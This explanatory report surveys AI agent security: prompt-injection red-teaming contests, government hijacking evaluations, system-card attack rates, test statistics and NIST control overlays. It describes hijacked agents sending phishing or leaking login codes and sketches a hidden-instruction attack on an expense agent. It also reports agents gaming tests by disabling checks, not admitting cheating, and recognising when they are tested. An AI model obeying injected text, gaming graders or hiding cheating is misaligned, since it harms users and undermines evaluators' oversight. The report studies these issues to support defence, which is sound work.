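A public competition brings in many more people than a government institute's few red-teamers, who may all think alike. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a broad contest in attacking agents run by Gray Swan. Gray Swan then organised a contest solely on indirect injection, with $40,000 in prizes and sponsorship from UK AISI and several AI companies. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of that contest, in which 464 participants attacked 13 frontier models.

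The competition had 41 scenarios: 18 with agents that used tools such as shopping or healthcare software, 15 with coding agents, and 8 with agents that operated a computer through its screen. In each, the participant controlled one piece of text and tried to cause one specified harmful action. The harmful actions resembled the agent's ordinary work, which made them harder to spot. For example, an agent sorting email might mark a message about a contract deadline as read, so the user misses the deadline.

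In 32 of the 41 scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent performed the harmful action and did not reveal the attack in its answer to the user. This is a realistic requirement, because users mostly see an agent's final answer and seldom read the log of its tool calls. A program checked whether the agent had performed the action, and a language model scored the answer for signs of the attack.

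After Gray Swan removed duplicates, there were 271,588 attempts, of which 8,648 (about 3.2%) succeeded, including at least one against every model. Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. However, participants could try an attack several times before asking for a verdict, and they asked for only 67,634 verdicts. The overall success rate per verdict was almost 13%. The range of harms an attacker can cause also matters. Participants broke Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the final results, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

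Dziemian and colleagues go too far in calling their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to a single-turn attack. Their reason is that participants could see the whole preceding conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. Real attackers do usually have to guess at both, but the number of successes kept rising roughly in line with the number of attempts, so the participants had evidently not run out of ideas, and more skilled ones might have done better. The organisers had also switched off most models' "thinking", the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. When they later replayed attacks on the Chinese model Kimi K2, 35% succeeded without thinking and 30% with it. One model is too few to settle whether thinking helps in general.

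The ranking of the models is probably more reliable than the rates. Participants saw the models under random aliases, so they couldn't single out a famous one, and most models faced between 130 and 160 different attackers. However, a few skilled people produced a large share of the successes, and participants chose where to spend their effort. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models did well, helped design the scenarios and supplied co-authors, which may make some readers suspicious. But Amazon and Meta also helped with the design, and their models were among the weaker ones.

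More capable models were not reliably safer. Dziemian and colleagues compared attack success rates with scores on a test of graduate-level science questions and found only a weak correlation (r = −0.31), which could easily be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar science scores, but attackers succeeded almost twice as often against Gemini. How a company trains its models seems to matter more than how capable they are, so a buyer can't infer an agent's security from its general ability.

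After the competition, the organisers replayed 2,679 successful attacks against all the models. The 44 that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. Attacks that had beaten the weak Qwen3 VL, from the Chinese company Alibaba, never worked on Opus 4.5. One family of nearly identical attacks succeeded in 21 scenarios and against nine models, which suggests that the models share a weakness in how they follow instructions. A testing institute can test weaker models efficiently by starting with attacks that beat a strong one. A strong model's resistance to attacks collected from weak models is very little evidence that it is secure.

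Gray Swan gave the US and UK institutes the full set of attacks from the competition, while each participating company received only the attacks on its own models and on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The institutes therefore had more complete data than any participating company on how attacks carry over between rivals' models. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* explains that the centre had contributed to the method of analysis and would use the data to improve its own measurements. Gray Swan has since held more rounds, including in April, June, July and August 2026, and *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) still names the US centre, under its newest name, as a partner.

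### Chinese and American models compared

CAISI's best-known hijacking results concern DeepSeek, a Chinese company that releases open-weight models. In September 2025, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the three, were on average 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than agents built on US frontier models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away the user's login details.

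Buyers can't judge how worried to be from a ratio alone, because twelve times a tiny risk may still be small. The rates for single tasks are more useful. Ticong (2025) reports in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* that attempts to make agents forward two-factor login codes succeeded 37% of the time on DeepSeek and 4% on the US models, which is a serious difference in absolute terms as well.

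The evaluation had a political purpose as well as a technical one. President Trump's AI Action Plan had directed CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the results as proof that "American AI dominates". This is a reason to look closely at how CAISI set up the comparison, but it does not make the results wrong. The Gray Swan competition independently found that open-weight models, several of them Chinese, were generally easier to hijack than Claude and GPT models.

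CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. CAISI tested it with HijackEval, a private benchmark in which agents work in a simulated office with artificial emails, calendar entries and documents. The benchmark used four attacker tasks and three places to hide the attacker's instructions. For each combination, CAISI tried 31 publicly available attacks on one set of scenarios, picked the one that worked best against the model being tested, and measured how well it worked on another set. This imitates an attacker who searches online for an attack that works.

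None of the public attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI then used an automated red-teaming system, which generates candidate attacks and searches for strong ones tailored to the model, and counted how many candidates it took before one succeeded. GLM-5.2 withstood more candidates than the other open-weight models, but fewer than the closed American ones. CAISI concluded that it was "probably" more robust against hijacking than other open-weight models. The caution is appropriate because the automated attacks covered only one attacker task and one place to hide the attack, with five runs per model.

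However, CAISI did not test the two sides under quite the same conditions. It used the American models through cloud services with the developers' extra safeguards switched on, as a customer would. It downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers, and it acknowledges that a test through Z.ai's service might have produced different results. This is the right comparison for a company choosing between subscribing to an American model and running a Chinese model on its own machines. It is less suitable for judging which developer has trained its model better, because part of the American advantage may come from filters around the model.

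The GLM-5.2 result shows that a Chinese open-weight model can resist common attacks, so knowing that a model is Chinese or open-weight is a poor substitute for testing it. Buyers can't always get such a test from CAISI. Its November 2025 evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking covered cyber skills, software engineering, science and mathematics. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) focused on the model's ability to attack others rather than its resistance to attack.

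### What developers report about their own models

Developers also publish hijacking results, usually in a system card, a document that accompanies a new model and describes its tests. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, has one of the most detailed comparisons. It gives the probability that an attacker succeeds within 15 tries on Gray Swan's benchmark, as Schneier on Security reports:

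| Model | Developer | Attacker succeeds within 15 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 20.8% |

The results suggest real progress for Anthropic and almost none between OpenAI's two models. But the company with the best result chose to publish the table. Companies that take part in Gray Swan's competitions also receive the attacks on their own models and could train against them. CAISI's private benchmark is less exposed to this problem, though outsiders can't examine it.

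Results also depend heavily on where the agent works. VentureBeat reported that an adaptive attacker succeeded against Opus 4.8 in 7.03% of single attempts when the model was coding, and in 2.09% with Anthropic's safeguards on. In a web browser, the figure was about 31% without safeguards. A browser agent is harder to protect because it can click, type and download, and it reads pages that anyone may have written. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attackers failed against Opus 5 in all 129 browser scenarios in Anthropic's own software, but it also cites OpenAI's admission that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

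Safeguards can make more difference than a newer model. Anthropic tested Opus 4.5 in its browser extension against an attacker that combined many known techniques and had 100 attempts per environment. Anthropic reports that 8.0% of attacks succeeded against the model alone and 1.4% with improved safeguards. For Sonnet 4, an older and weaker model, the safeguards cut the rate from 13.8% to 2.0%, well below the rate for Opus 4.5 without them.

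The reported attack success rates against Opus 4.5 include 0.5% of attempts in the public competition, 2.5% when the organisers replayed attacks that had beaten at least one model, 4.7% for single strong attacks on Gray Swan's benchmark, and the two browser figures. All of these can be correct, because they measure different things. A rate means very little unless it is quoted with the attacker, the setting and the number of tries.

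Many developers don't publish enough data to show how easily their agents can be hijacked. VentureBeat compared what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google disclosed in early 2026 and found large gaps. For example, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2 gives no figures on how the model's defences hold up under sustained attack. A national institute can fill some of these gaps by testing every major model in the same way.

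### Unknown attacks and unfamiliar tools

A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but no number of failed attacks can rule out a weakness that a new attack might expose. The attack success rate against Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 11% to 81% because people tried new attacks, with no change to the model. Dziemian and colleagues also point to defences that had reported an attack success rate of zero until researchers tailored attacks to them. The zeros for GLM-5.2 and for Opus 5 in the browser likewise don't rule out a successful new attack, and they also carry the statistical uncertainty of a limited number of trials.

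Most of these tests also limit the attacker to a single message. A real attacker could send an email, see how the assistant reacts and write a better one. Jailbreaking, a related attack in which the user tries to talk a model into answering forbidden requests, provides some evidence that extra messages help the attacker. VentureBeat cites a test of GPT-5.2 by the firm Promptfoo in which the success rate rose from 4.3% to 78.5% when the attacker could spread the attempt over several turns. Hijacking might not follow the same pattern, because the attacker often can't see the agent's replies, but single-message tests can't show whether it does.

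A result may not carry over to an agent with different tools, either. Suppose a hospital connects a well-tested model to its appointment system. AgentDojo has no appointment system, so nobody has checked whether a hostile note in a patient's file could make the agent cancel operations. The hospital's agent might be far more dangerous than the tested one, or safer if it cannot send data out. The ranking of models can change too. In the public competition, nearly every model was easiest to hijack when it used ordinary tools, but Opus 4.5 was easiest to hijack when it operated a computer screen. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) tests whether security comparisons among 13 models hold when the attack arrives by a different route.

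Testing finished products comes closer to actual use. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a three-week public contest in which Gray Swan offers large prizes for injections that work against agents as sold, including their scaffolds. The contest still doesn't cover whatever the customer adds. The hospital would have to write its own user tasks and injection tasks around its appointment system, much as NIST's staff did when they found that AgentDojo had no test for running a stranger's program. That took NIST's staff several days, even though they already knew how to build such tests.

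## Making security tests comparable and trustworthy

Two laboratories hired to test the hospital's agent could report very different hijacking rates without either making a mistake. Each laboratory must choose a scaffold, tools, time limits, a number of attempts, a grader and a set of tasks, and each choice can change the result. In early 2026 NIST published two documents on making such choices and analysing the results. Both are mainly about measuring what models can do, so security testers have to adapt them.

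### Why two laboratories disagree

Changing the scaffold, also called the harness, can alter a score more than changing the model. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming tasks, with a standard scaffold and 55.4% with Anthropic's own. That is a difference of 9.5 percentage points, while researchers often present gains of two to four points as a meaningful advance.

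The choice of scaffold can also change how models rank against each other. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measures the agreement between rankings of the same models on the same tasks under different scaffolds. Agreement was 0.85 on one benchmark and only 0.15 on another, though the lower figure is very uncertain. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports a small experiment with 15 customer service tasks, in which GPT-4o tied with one of two Claude models under one scaffold and finished last under another.

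These experiments measured capability, but the scaffold probably matters at least as much for hijacking, because it determines how a stranger's email is presented to the model and which tool calls need a person's approval.

Tool access is another source of disagreement. CAISI ran SWE-bench Verified, an older set of programming tasks, with internet access, while other evaluators ran it without. According to NIST's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, CAISI discovered this only by reading the step-by-step transcripts of agents' actions that others had posted. In a hijacking test, an agent with no internet access can't send stolen files to an attacker's website, so it will look safer than the same agent with a browser.

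Test results depend on how many steps the agent may take and how many attempts the attacker gets. An agent limited to ten steps might stop before it opens the poisoned email, and the test would count it as having resisted. An attacker with more attempts will succeed more often, as the earlier results for Opus 4.5 showed. Graders can also disagree about the same test run. The attacker's goal matters too, and a laboratory whose attacks tell the agent to send harmless emails will probably record more hijackings than one whose attacks call for a multi-step extortion.

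The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from a group of government bodies, warns that even the same model may have materially different capabilities on different cloud providers, for example because one of them has compressed it.

### NIST's draft guidance on benchmarks

NIST released the initial public draft of AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, on 30 January 2026. The comment period ended on 31 March, but the International Network's guide, which builds on AI 800-2, still linked to the draft in July. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft is primarily for technical staff who evaluate AI systems, though buyers of these systems may also benefit.

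The draft starts by saying that evaluators should decide what they want to learn before they choose a benchmark. For example, a test can measure how often a stranger who sends one email can make an email assistant forward private mail, but "Is this email assistant secure?" is too vague to measure.

The draft has four design principles for running the test, which are comparability, resemblance to real use, cost control and performance optimisation (adjusting the set-up until the model does as well as it can). Evaluators should also document their settings, track results and look for bugs. When they report, they should state how uncertain the results are, consider publishing results for individual tasks as well as averages, and qualify their claims. The draft also lists releasing transcripts as an emerging practice.

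These principles can conflict. The International Network advises evaluators to grade every model the same way but allows different prompts when the aim is to find out what each model can do. Security testers face a similar choice. Using identical attacks on every agent favours any developer that has trained its model against them, but if testers tailor the attacks, the result depends partly on how hard the red team worked on each agent. A reasonable compromise is to give the attackers the same budget for every agent and to report that budget. CAISI did roughly this when it tested GLM-5.2 with public attacks, choosing the strongest of the same 31 for each model.

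Testers also need to keep the tasks used for tuning separate from those used for the final result. The International Network suggests using two to five tasks for a first look, 70–80% for tuning, and the remaining 20–30% only for the reported score. In a hijacking test, testers need to separate the attacks in the same way, as in the US institute's January 2025 experiment.

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) objects that the draft concentrates on average accuracy and neglects reliability. The Princeton researchers had studied 14 models in over 500 benchmark runs, repeating each task five times. An agent that succeeds 70% of the time might always fail on the same tasks, in which case an operator can avoid giving it those tasks. It might instead fail unpredictably on different ones, and then the operator can't tell which tasks to avoid. Like the US institute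 in its hijacking tests, the researchers also object to averages that treat all failures alike.

This criticism matters even more for security, because attackers look for the weakest point rather than the average. NIST's draft does mention measuring worst-case behaviour, but it treats this as an emerging practice. The Princeton researchers want evaluators to report worst cases and the severity of failures routinely.

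AI 800-2 covers agents, but only in automated benchmarks. NIST expects to write guidelines for other kinds of evaluation. In August 2026, NIST (2026) announced a broader framework, TEVV-Athlon, to assess the real-world effects of AI systems, including agents. The International Network's guide excludes both agent tests and red-teaming. A laboratory that follows AI 800-2 will therefore document a hijacking test properly, but it must decide for itself how hard to attack.

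### A fixed set of tasks and the class it stands for

AI 800-3, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, came out as a finished report on 19 February 2026. NIST's accompanying summary, *New Report*, distinguishes two quantities that evaluators often confuse. Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on the questions in a test, while generalized accuracy is its expected performance on the wider class of similar questions.

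The same distinction applies to hijacking. Let pᵢ be the chance that a given attack hijacks the agent in task i. Then, for a test with n tasks,

rate on this test = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) ÷ n

rate on the wider class = the expected value of p for a task drawn at random from that class

If an attack always works on 50 of a test's 100 tasks and never works on the other 50, anyone who repeats the test will get exactly 50%. The rate on these tasks is therefore certain. But another 100 tasks of the same kind might include 43 vulnerable ones, or 58, so the margin of error for all tasks of this kind is about ten percentage points in either direction.

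Many evaluators calculate a standard error by dividing the standard deviation of the results by √n. In this example, that gives the ten-point margin, which is correct for the wider class but much too large for the fixed test. NIST found the same pattern in models' answers to GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. It also found that two models can differ significantly on the fixed questions without differing significantly on the wider class. The hospital would therefore have little reason to expect one vendor's agent to beat a rival's on its own tasks, even if the vendor truthfully claimed that it had done so on a benchmark.

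Repeating each task helps only up to a point. If testers try each task k times, the variance of their estimate for the wider class is

σ² ÷ n + m ÷ (nk)

where σ² is the variance of p between tasks and m is the average of p(1 − p). More repetitions shrink the second term, but only more tasks can shrink the first.

NIST recommends considering a generalized linear mixed model, a statistical method that is common in other fields but that few AI evaluators use. In a simple version, each AI model has an ability and each question has a difficulty, and the chance p of a correct answer depends on the gap between them:

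log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = ability − difficulty

The analyst fits all the results together, using every model's answers to estimate how hard each question is. NIST tried this on 22 models and three benchmarks, and often got narrower margins of error than with simpler methods. The method requires extra assumptions about the data, but provides ways to check some of them.

The method can also separate differences between questions from inconsistency on the same question. The models in NIST's study averaged about 83% on both a set of logic questions and a set of questions about tables. On the table questions, they were more consistent than on the logic questions when they repeated the same question, but their performance varied more from one question to another. In a hijacking test, the same analysis could show whether an attack works occasionally in every task or nearly always in a few.

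NIST demonstrated all this on question-and-answer benchmarks, where the questions can plausibly be treated as a sample from a larger class. That is harder to justify for attacks, because someone invented AgentDojo's injection tasks and real attackers don't choose theirs at random. The 140 pairs in the travel environment also share only seven injection tasks, so they provide much less evidence than 140 unrelated tests would.

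### Eleven hijackings in 100 tasks, and none in 300 attempts

Suppose that a laboratory runs 100 independent tasks and records 11 hijackings. The measured rate is 11%, but the true rate could be higher or lower. The Wilson interval, a standard way to estimate the plausible range, is

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p̂ is the measured rate, n is the number of tasks, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p̂ = 0.11 and n = 100, the interval runs from about 6% to 19%. (Under the method's assumptions, about 95% of intervals calculated this way contain the true rate.)

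If a second laboratory finds 17 hijackings in 100 tasks, it has not contradicted the first, because chance could easily produce a difference of that size. Chance produces even larger differences in smaller tests. When *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* reran one agent on the same 15 tasks with identical settings, the score rose from 0.733 to 0.867, a difference of only two tasks.

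A result of zero is especially easy to misread. If the true hijacking rate is p, the chance of seeing no hijackings in n independent attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still compatible with that result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

If testers make 300 attempts to hijack an agent and none succeeds, the true success rate could still be about 1%, by what statisticians call the rule of three. For a company that runs the agent a million times a day, a 1% rate means 10,000 hijackings a day if every run meets such an attack, or ten if only one run in a thousand does. To show that the rate is below one in a million, testers would need about three million attempts without a hijacking.

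Even that would apply only to attacks like those in the test.

### Agents that cheat, and models that recognise a test

A precise score is of little use if the agent got it by exploiting a fault in the test. Hamin and Edelman, writing for CAISI in November 2025, define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is intended to measure and how the evaluators built it. They distinguish two types of cheating, solution contamination, where the model gets information that gives away the answer, and grader gaming, where it satisfies the automatic grader without doing the intended work.

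CAISI built a tool that uses AI models to search its old transcripts for cheating. It found that an agent had succeeded by cheating in at least the following shares of logs.

| Benchmark | What the agents did | Type | Share of logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking exercises) | Searched the internet for answers and walkthroughs | Solution contamination | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | Looked up or installed newer versions of the code | Solution contamination | 0.1% |
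| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks in order to pass the tests | Grader gaming | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, CAISI's internal version (software vulnerabilities) | Crashed the server without using the intended vulnerability | Grader gaming | 4.80% |

Most of these rates are too small to change a model's score much, but 4.80% could easily reverse the ranking of two similar models. Cheating also penalises models that follow the intent of the instructions. NIST's *Background* to the study cites larger effects elsewhere. When the evaluation company Scale AI blocked access to Hugging Face, a website that hosted many of the benchmarks, performance fell by about 15%.

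More recently, AISI, the British institute, reported that every model it tested for cheating tried to cheat, and that the models did not reliably admit it when asked. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4 in cyber tests. This figure isn't comparable with CAISI's, because AISI counted attempts to cheat, while CAISI counted successes achieved by cheating.

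CAISI responded by running its programming tests offline and limiting internet access in its cyber tests to installing software and visiting approved websites. It also rewrote its instructions, some of which had been unclear or too strict. For example, the old CVE-Bench prompt told agents not to look up more details about a vulnerability, and CAISI made clear that they may download and inspect the program's source code, as a human researcher would. Clearer rules make it easier to tell cheating from ingenuity. They also matter for security, because an agent that breaks a clear rule to get a better score shows the third class of risk in NIST's request, misbehaviour without an attacker.

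A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) states that frontier models can often recognise tests, and offers a way to measure how recognisable a given benchmark is. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) recounts that an outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable. But recognition doesn't always change behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study from the same year in which models' statements that they were being tested had little effect on what they did. It also cites a 2025 experiment in which researchers trained a model to act differently when it recognised a test. A simulated office with obviously invented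 emails could therefore make an agent look more secure than it is, but there is too little evidence to say by how much. Testers should report when a model says it is being tested, though a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

### Testing on data that developers never see

In July 2026, NIST launched AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), a testbed that keeps its test data secret. Organisations give NIST original datasets that others can't access, each with a task to perform on it. Developers submit models, which NIST tests in a closed environment, and they receive their scores but never the data. According to NIST's road map (2026), the secrecy is meant to prevent contamination, in which a model has seen the test material during training and so appears more capable than it is.

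NIST also protects the submitted models. It publishes the scores on a leaderboard that lists the model, dataset, task and a measure of uncertainty. AITE launched with three tests and results from a single model, and NIST plans to add more in four phases. NIST's *FAQs* warn that results on so few tasks may not carry over to new ones.

NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* describes its first three tasks as image analysis for quantum science, genomics and public safety, so AITE doesn't test agent security yet. Keeping test data secret could still work for hijacking tests, since a developer can't train against attacks it has never seen. But secrecy doesn't correct a faulty grader, and a model can recognise an artificial setting even if the data is new to it.

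Testers also struggle to keep their data secret when a developer insists on running the model itself, because the developer could record any hidden attack they send to its servers. NIST's *Announcement* (2026) describes an agreement under which CAISI and the non-profit OpenMined are researching ways to run evaluations while keeping the data, the model or the benchmark confidential.

### Why attack sets wear out

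NIST has long supplied laboratories with physical reference materials, such as steel with a certified carbon content. A laboratory measures the sample, compares its result with the certified value and corrects its instruments. The steel contains the same amount of carbon no matter how many laboratories measure it, and publishing the value does no harm.

A set of test attacks becomes less useful once it is public, because developers can train against it. An agent's hijacking rate also depends on the attacker, so it has no single true value, unlike the carbon content of a piece of steel.

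The obvious remedy is to hide the test and replace it regularly. In FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Max Fenkell of Scale AI argued for hidden data on the grounds that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests. Scale and the US centre kept the data for their new benchmark of 600 chemistry questions hidden from models for that reason.

However, outsiders often find the faults in a test, and secrecy makes that harder. Users of SWE-bench Verified discovered that agents could find information about later versions of the code in a project's history. NIST notes that because the benchmark's logs were public, people could check how much this had affected the leaderboard. If the test had been hidden, everyone would have had to rely on the evaluators to notice the problem and admit it. The Princeton University researchers found grading errors in another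 public benchmark, which tests customer service, and when they removed the affected tasks, nearly all agents looked better at predicting their own failures.

NIST suggests publishing data on a representative subset of tasks and keeping the rest hidden. An institute could also publish each set of attacks after retiring it, so that outsiders could check old results without revealing the current attacks. This would restore much of the transparency lost by keeping tests hidden, although buyers would still have to take the newest results on trust.

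Replacing the attacks also makes results harder to compare between editions. If an agent's hijacking rate falls from 10% to 5%, the agent may have improved, or the new attacks may be weaker. To find out, the institute has to run some of the same agents, unchanged, against both sets of attacks and estimate the difference in difficulty. NIST's mixed models are well suited to this. The comparison requires access to old models, which companies often withdraw.

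Hidden, regularly replaced attacks therefore seem worthwhile for comparing products, provided the institute publishes its methods and retired tests. Secrecy keeps a test useful for longer, but the test still goes out of date when attackers invent something new, so the institute needs red-teamers to write new attacks for as long as anyone relies on the results.

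## Adapting existing security controls to agents

A hijacking test can reveal a weakness, but the agent's operator must then decide what to change. Many organisations with a security department already work through a catalogue of controls, which are safeguards such as limiting access, keeping logs and scanning for known weaknesses. NIST publishes the catalogue that US federal agencies follow, Special Publication 800-53 (SP 800-53), and has been adapting it to AI since 2025. Much of the catalogue suits agents well. The main exception is the advice on checking incoming data, because a hostile email can have the same format as a harmless one.

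### From catalogue to overlay

Every control in SP 800-53 has a code. AC-6, for example, belongs to the access control family and covers least privilege. Some controls have enhancements, which are more specific versions with an extra number in brackets after the code. Many controls also leave blanks for the organisation to fill in, such as how often it scans its systems for weaknesses under RA-5.

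No system needs every control in the catalogue, so SP 800-53B offers ready-made selections, called baselines, for systems whose failure would do low, moderate or high damage. Assessors use SP 800-53A to check whether an organisation has put its controls in place.

A control overlay adapts the catalogue to one kind of system. Its writers select controls, alter them where the system carries unusual risks, fill in blanks and add advice for the people who will implement them, as NIST explains. Any group can write an overlay. Pillitteri and Vassilev (2025), in *Learn about the New NIST SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI*, propose four steps for the AI overlays:

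1. Define the use case, for example staff using a language model to summarise documents.
2. Work out which risks AI adds in that case, such as indirect prompt injection.
3. Choose controls for each risk and tailor them.
4. Compare the result with the controls the organisation already has, and look for gaps.

They illustrate the third step with model poisoning, in which someone corrupts a model to plant a backdoor or make it perform badly. They match it with eleven controls, including least privilege, control over configuration changes, software integrity checks and supplier checks. NIST then publishes each overlay as a draft for comment.

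In January 2026, NIST released an annotated outline of an overlay for predictive AI, such as systems that forecast machine failures or screen job applicants (NIST, 2026). The outline shows what the entries might look like. Each entry gives the relevant stage of the system's life, any assumptions, the tailored text and the identifiers of related attacks in NIST's taxonomy. For RA-5, NIST specified that an organisation should scan when the system goes into use, after any significant change to the model or its data pipeline, and at intervals that depend on the risk.

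NIST left the requirement itself unchanged in all eleven such entries in the outline. Apart from the blank in RA-5, it rewrote only the explanatory text. This fits Pillitteri and Vassilev's view that the controls for AI systems will "largely be similar" to those for any other software. That view is plausible for a model that only outputs a forecast, but less plausible for an agent that reads email from strangers and acts on it.

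### The unfinished overlays for agents

NIST announced its Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) project with a concept paper on 14 August 2025. The paper's premise, quoted by MeriTalk, is that modern AI systems are "predominantly software" but pose different security risks from traditional software. The paper proposed five use cases, two of them for agents.

Abaya, of the IT company Pellera Technologies, has summarised the scenarios. The single-agent use case includes an office assistant with access to a worker's email, files and calendar, and a coding assistant that can edit a company's code, run tests and help release the result. In the multi-agent scenario, one agent reads receipts, another checks expense claims against company policy, and a third sends approved claims for payment.

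NIST hoped to publish a first draft overlay early in fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025. In its January outline, NIST moved the target to the third quarter, which ended in June 2026. In early December 2026, the project page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, still listed only the concept paper and the outline. The visible change since January was the project's new name, COSIS, which NIST adopted in October to comply with the executive order on "Super Intelligence".

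| Planned volume | Subject | Published by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| IR 8605 | Overview and method | Outline |
| IR 8605A | Predictive AI | Outline with sample controls |
| IR 8605B | Generative AI assistants | Use case in the concept paper |
| IR 8605C | Controls for AI developers | Use case in the concept paper |
| IR 8605D | Single agents and multi-agent systems | Use cases in the concept paper |

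NIST also planned to release the volumes in this order, with agents last. Starting with predictive AI lets NIST settle the format on a familiar technology. But organisations are deploying agents now, and the wait could be long. NIST intends to finish all the volumes in 2027, "pending available resources", and it has already missed two dates for the first draft.

The outline assumes that an organisation has a working security programme and has already implemented the moderate baseline. DHInsights' *NIST retrofits cybersecurity playbook for AI age* (2025) quotes the concept paper's warning that the overlays will "not be a comprehensive set of controls for securing an enterprise". A federal agency can build on these existing measures, but a small firm that has just bought an email agent probably can't, because it has never put them in place. NIST has invited suggestions for a different starting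 point.

### Two companion documents

The Cyber AI Profile (NIST IR 8596) is meant to help people decide what to do first. It applies NIST's Cybersecurity Framework to AI. The framework is a list of broad goals, such as detecting attacks and recovering from them. According to Mondaq's *NIST Issues Preliminary Draft Of Cyber AI Profile*, the profile gives each goal a proposed priority from 1 to 3 in three areas: securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attackers who use AI. NIST released a preliminary draft on 16 December 2025, took comments until 30 January 2026 and planned to follow it with an initial public draft.

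The last two areas are outside the overlays, which are about protecting the AI system itself. A security manager could use the profile to decide whether monitoring a new agent should come before training staff to spot AI-written phishing, but the profile is not detailed enough for an engineer to set the agent's permissions. Mondaq's *NIST Releases Draft Framework For AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* notes that the profile adds AI-specific considerations to the existing framework without replacing it.

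SP 800-218A is for model developers. According to NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases*, it extends NIST's guidance on secure software development to generative AI, identifies the parts of a model that matter most for security, and gives good practices for protecting them. A company that trains its own model needs this advice to protect the training data and weights from tampering. Companies that rent a model can't carry out most of it, but they can ask their supplier about the same practices. In its overlay for developers, NIST plans to connect SP 800-218A to the control catalogue.

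### An agent that files expense claims

Suppose a company gives an agent access to its employees' email. When an employee asks it to claim the costs of a trip to Denver, the agent finds the receipts, fills in a claim and submits it to the company's expense system. An attacker sends the employee a fake hotel bill containing hidden instructions for the agent to claim $900, have the money paid into an outside account and forward any messages about salaries.

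Least privilege (AC-6) deals with much of this attack. The agent needs to read mail and create claims, but not to send mail or change bank details. If the expense system always takes the employee's account number from the payroll records, and the agent can't edit those records, the hidden text can't redirect the payment. These limits hold even if the model follows every instruction from the attacker, because the mail server and the expense system enforce them.

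NIST's outline already extends AC-6, the least-privilege control, to AI agents. It recommends considering a separate identity for each automated service and restricting service accounts to specific data. But an agent that files claims from emailed receipts may need to search the whole mailbox, because nobody knows in advance which messages contain receipts. Its needs also change from one task to the next. Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents* describes how this complicates least privilege, which works best when an administrator can list the necessary permissions beforehand. Even with restricted access, the agent could still file a false claim for $900, because its job requires permission to file claims.

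Information flow enforcement (AC-4) restricts where data may go. The company could let data pass from the mailbox only to the expense system, which would stop the salary messages from leaving. The principle is decades old, and both *RATION* (2026), a paper on risk-based access control for agents, and *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) cite a 1976 mathematical model of secure information flow.

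Rules about how data moves between systems carry over to agents easily, but rules about how data moves inside an agent are harder to enforce. Traditional software can label each piece of data and keep that label as the data moves. Once a model has read an employee's request and an attacker's bill in the same prompt, nobody can tell which of them produced a given word of its output. It would be safer to treat everything the model writes from then on as untrusted, but the agent could then do hardly anything useful after opening an email.

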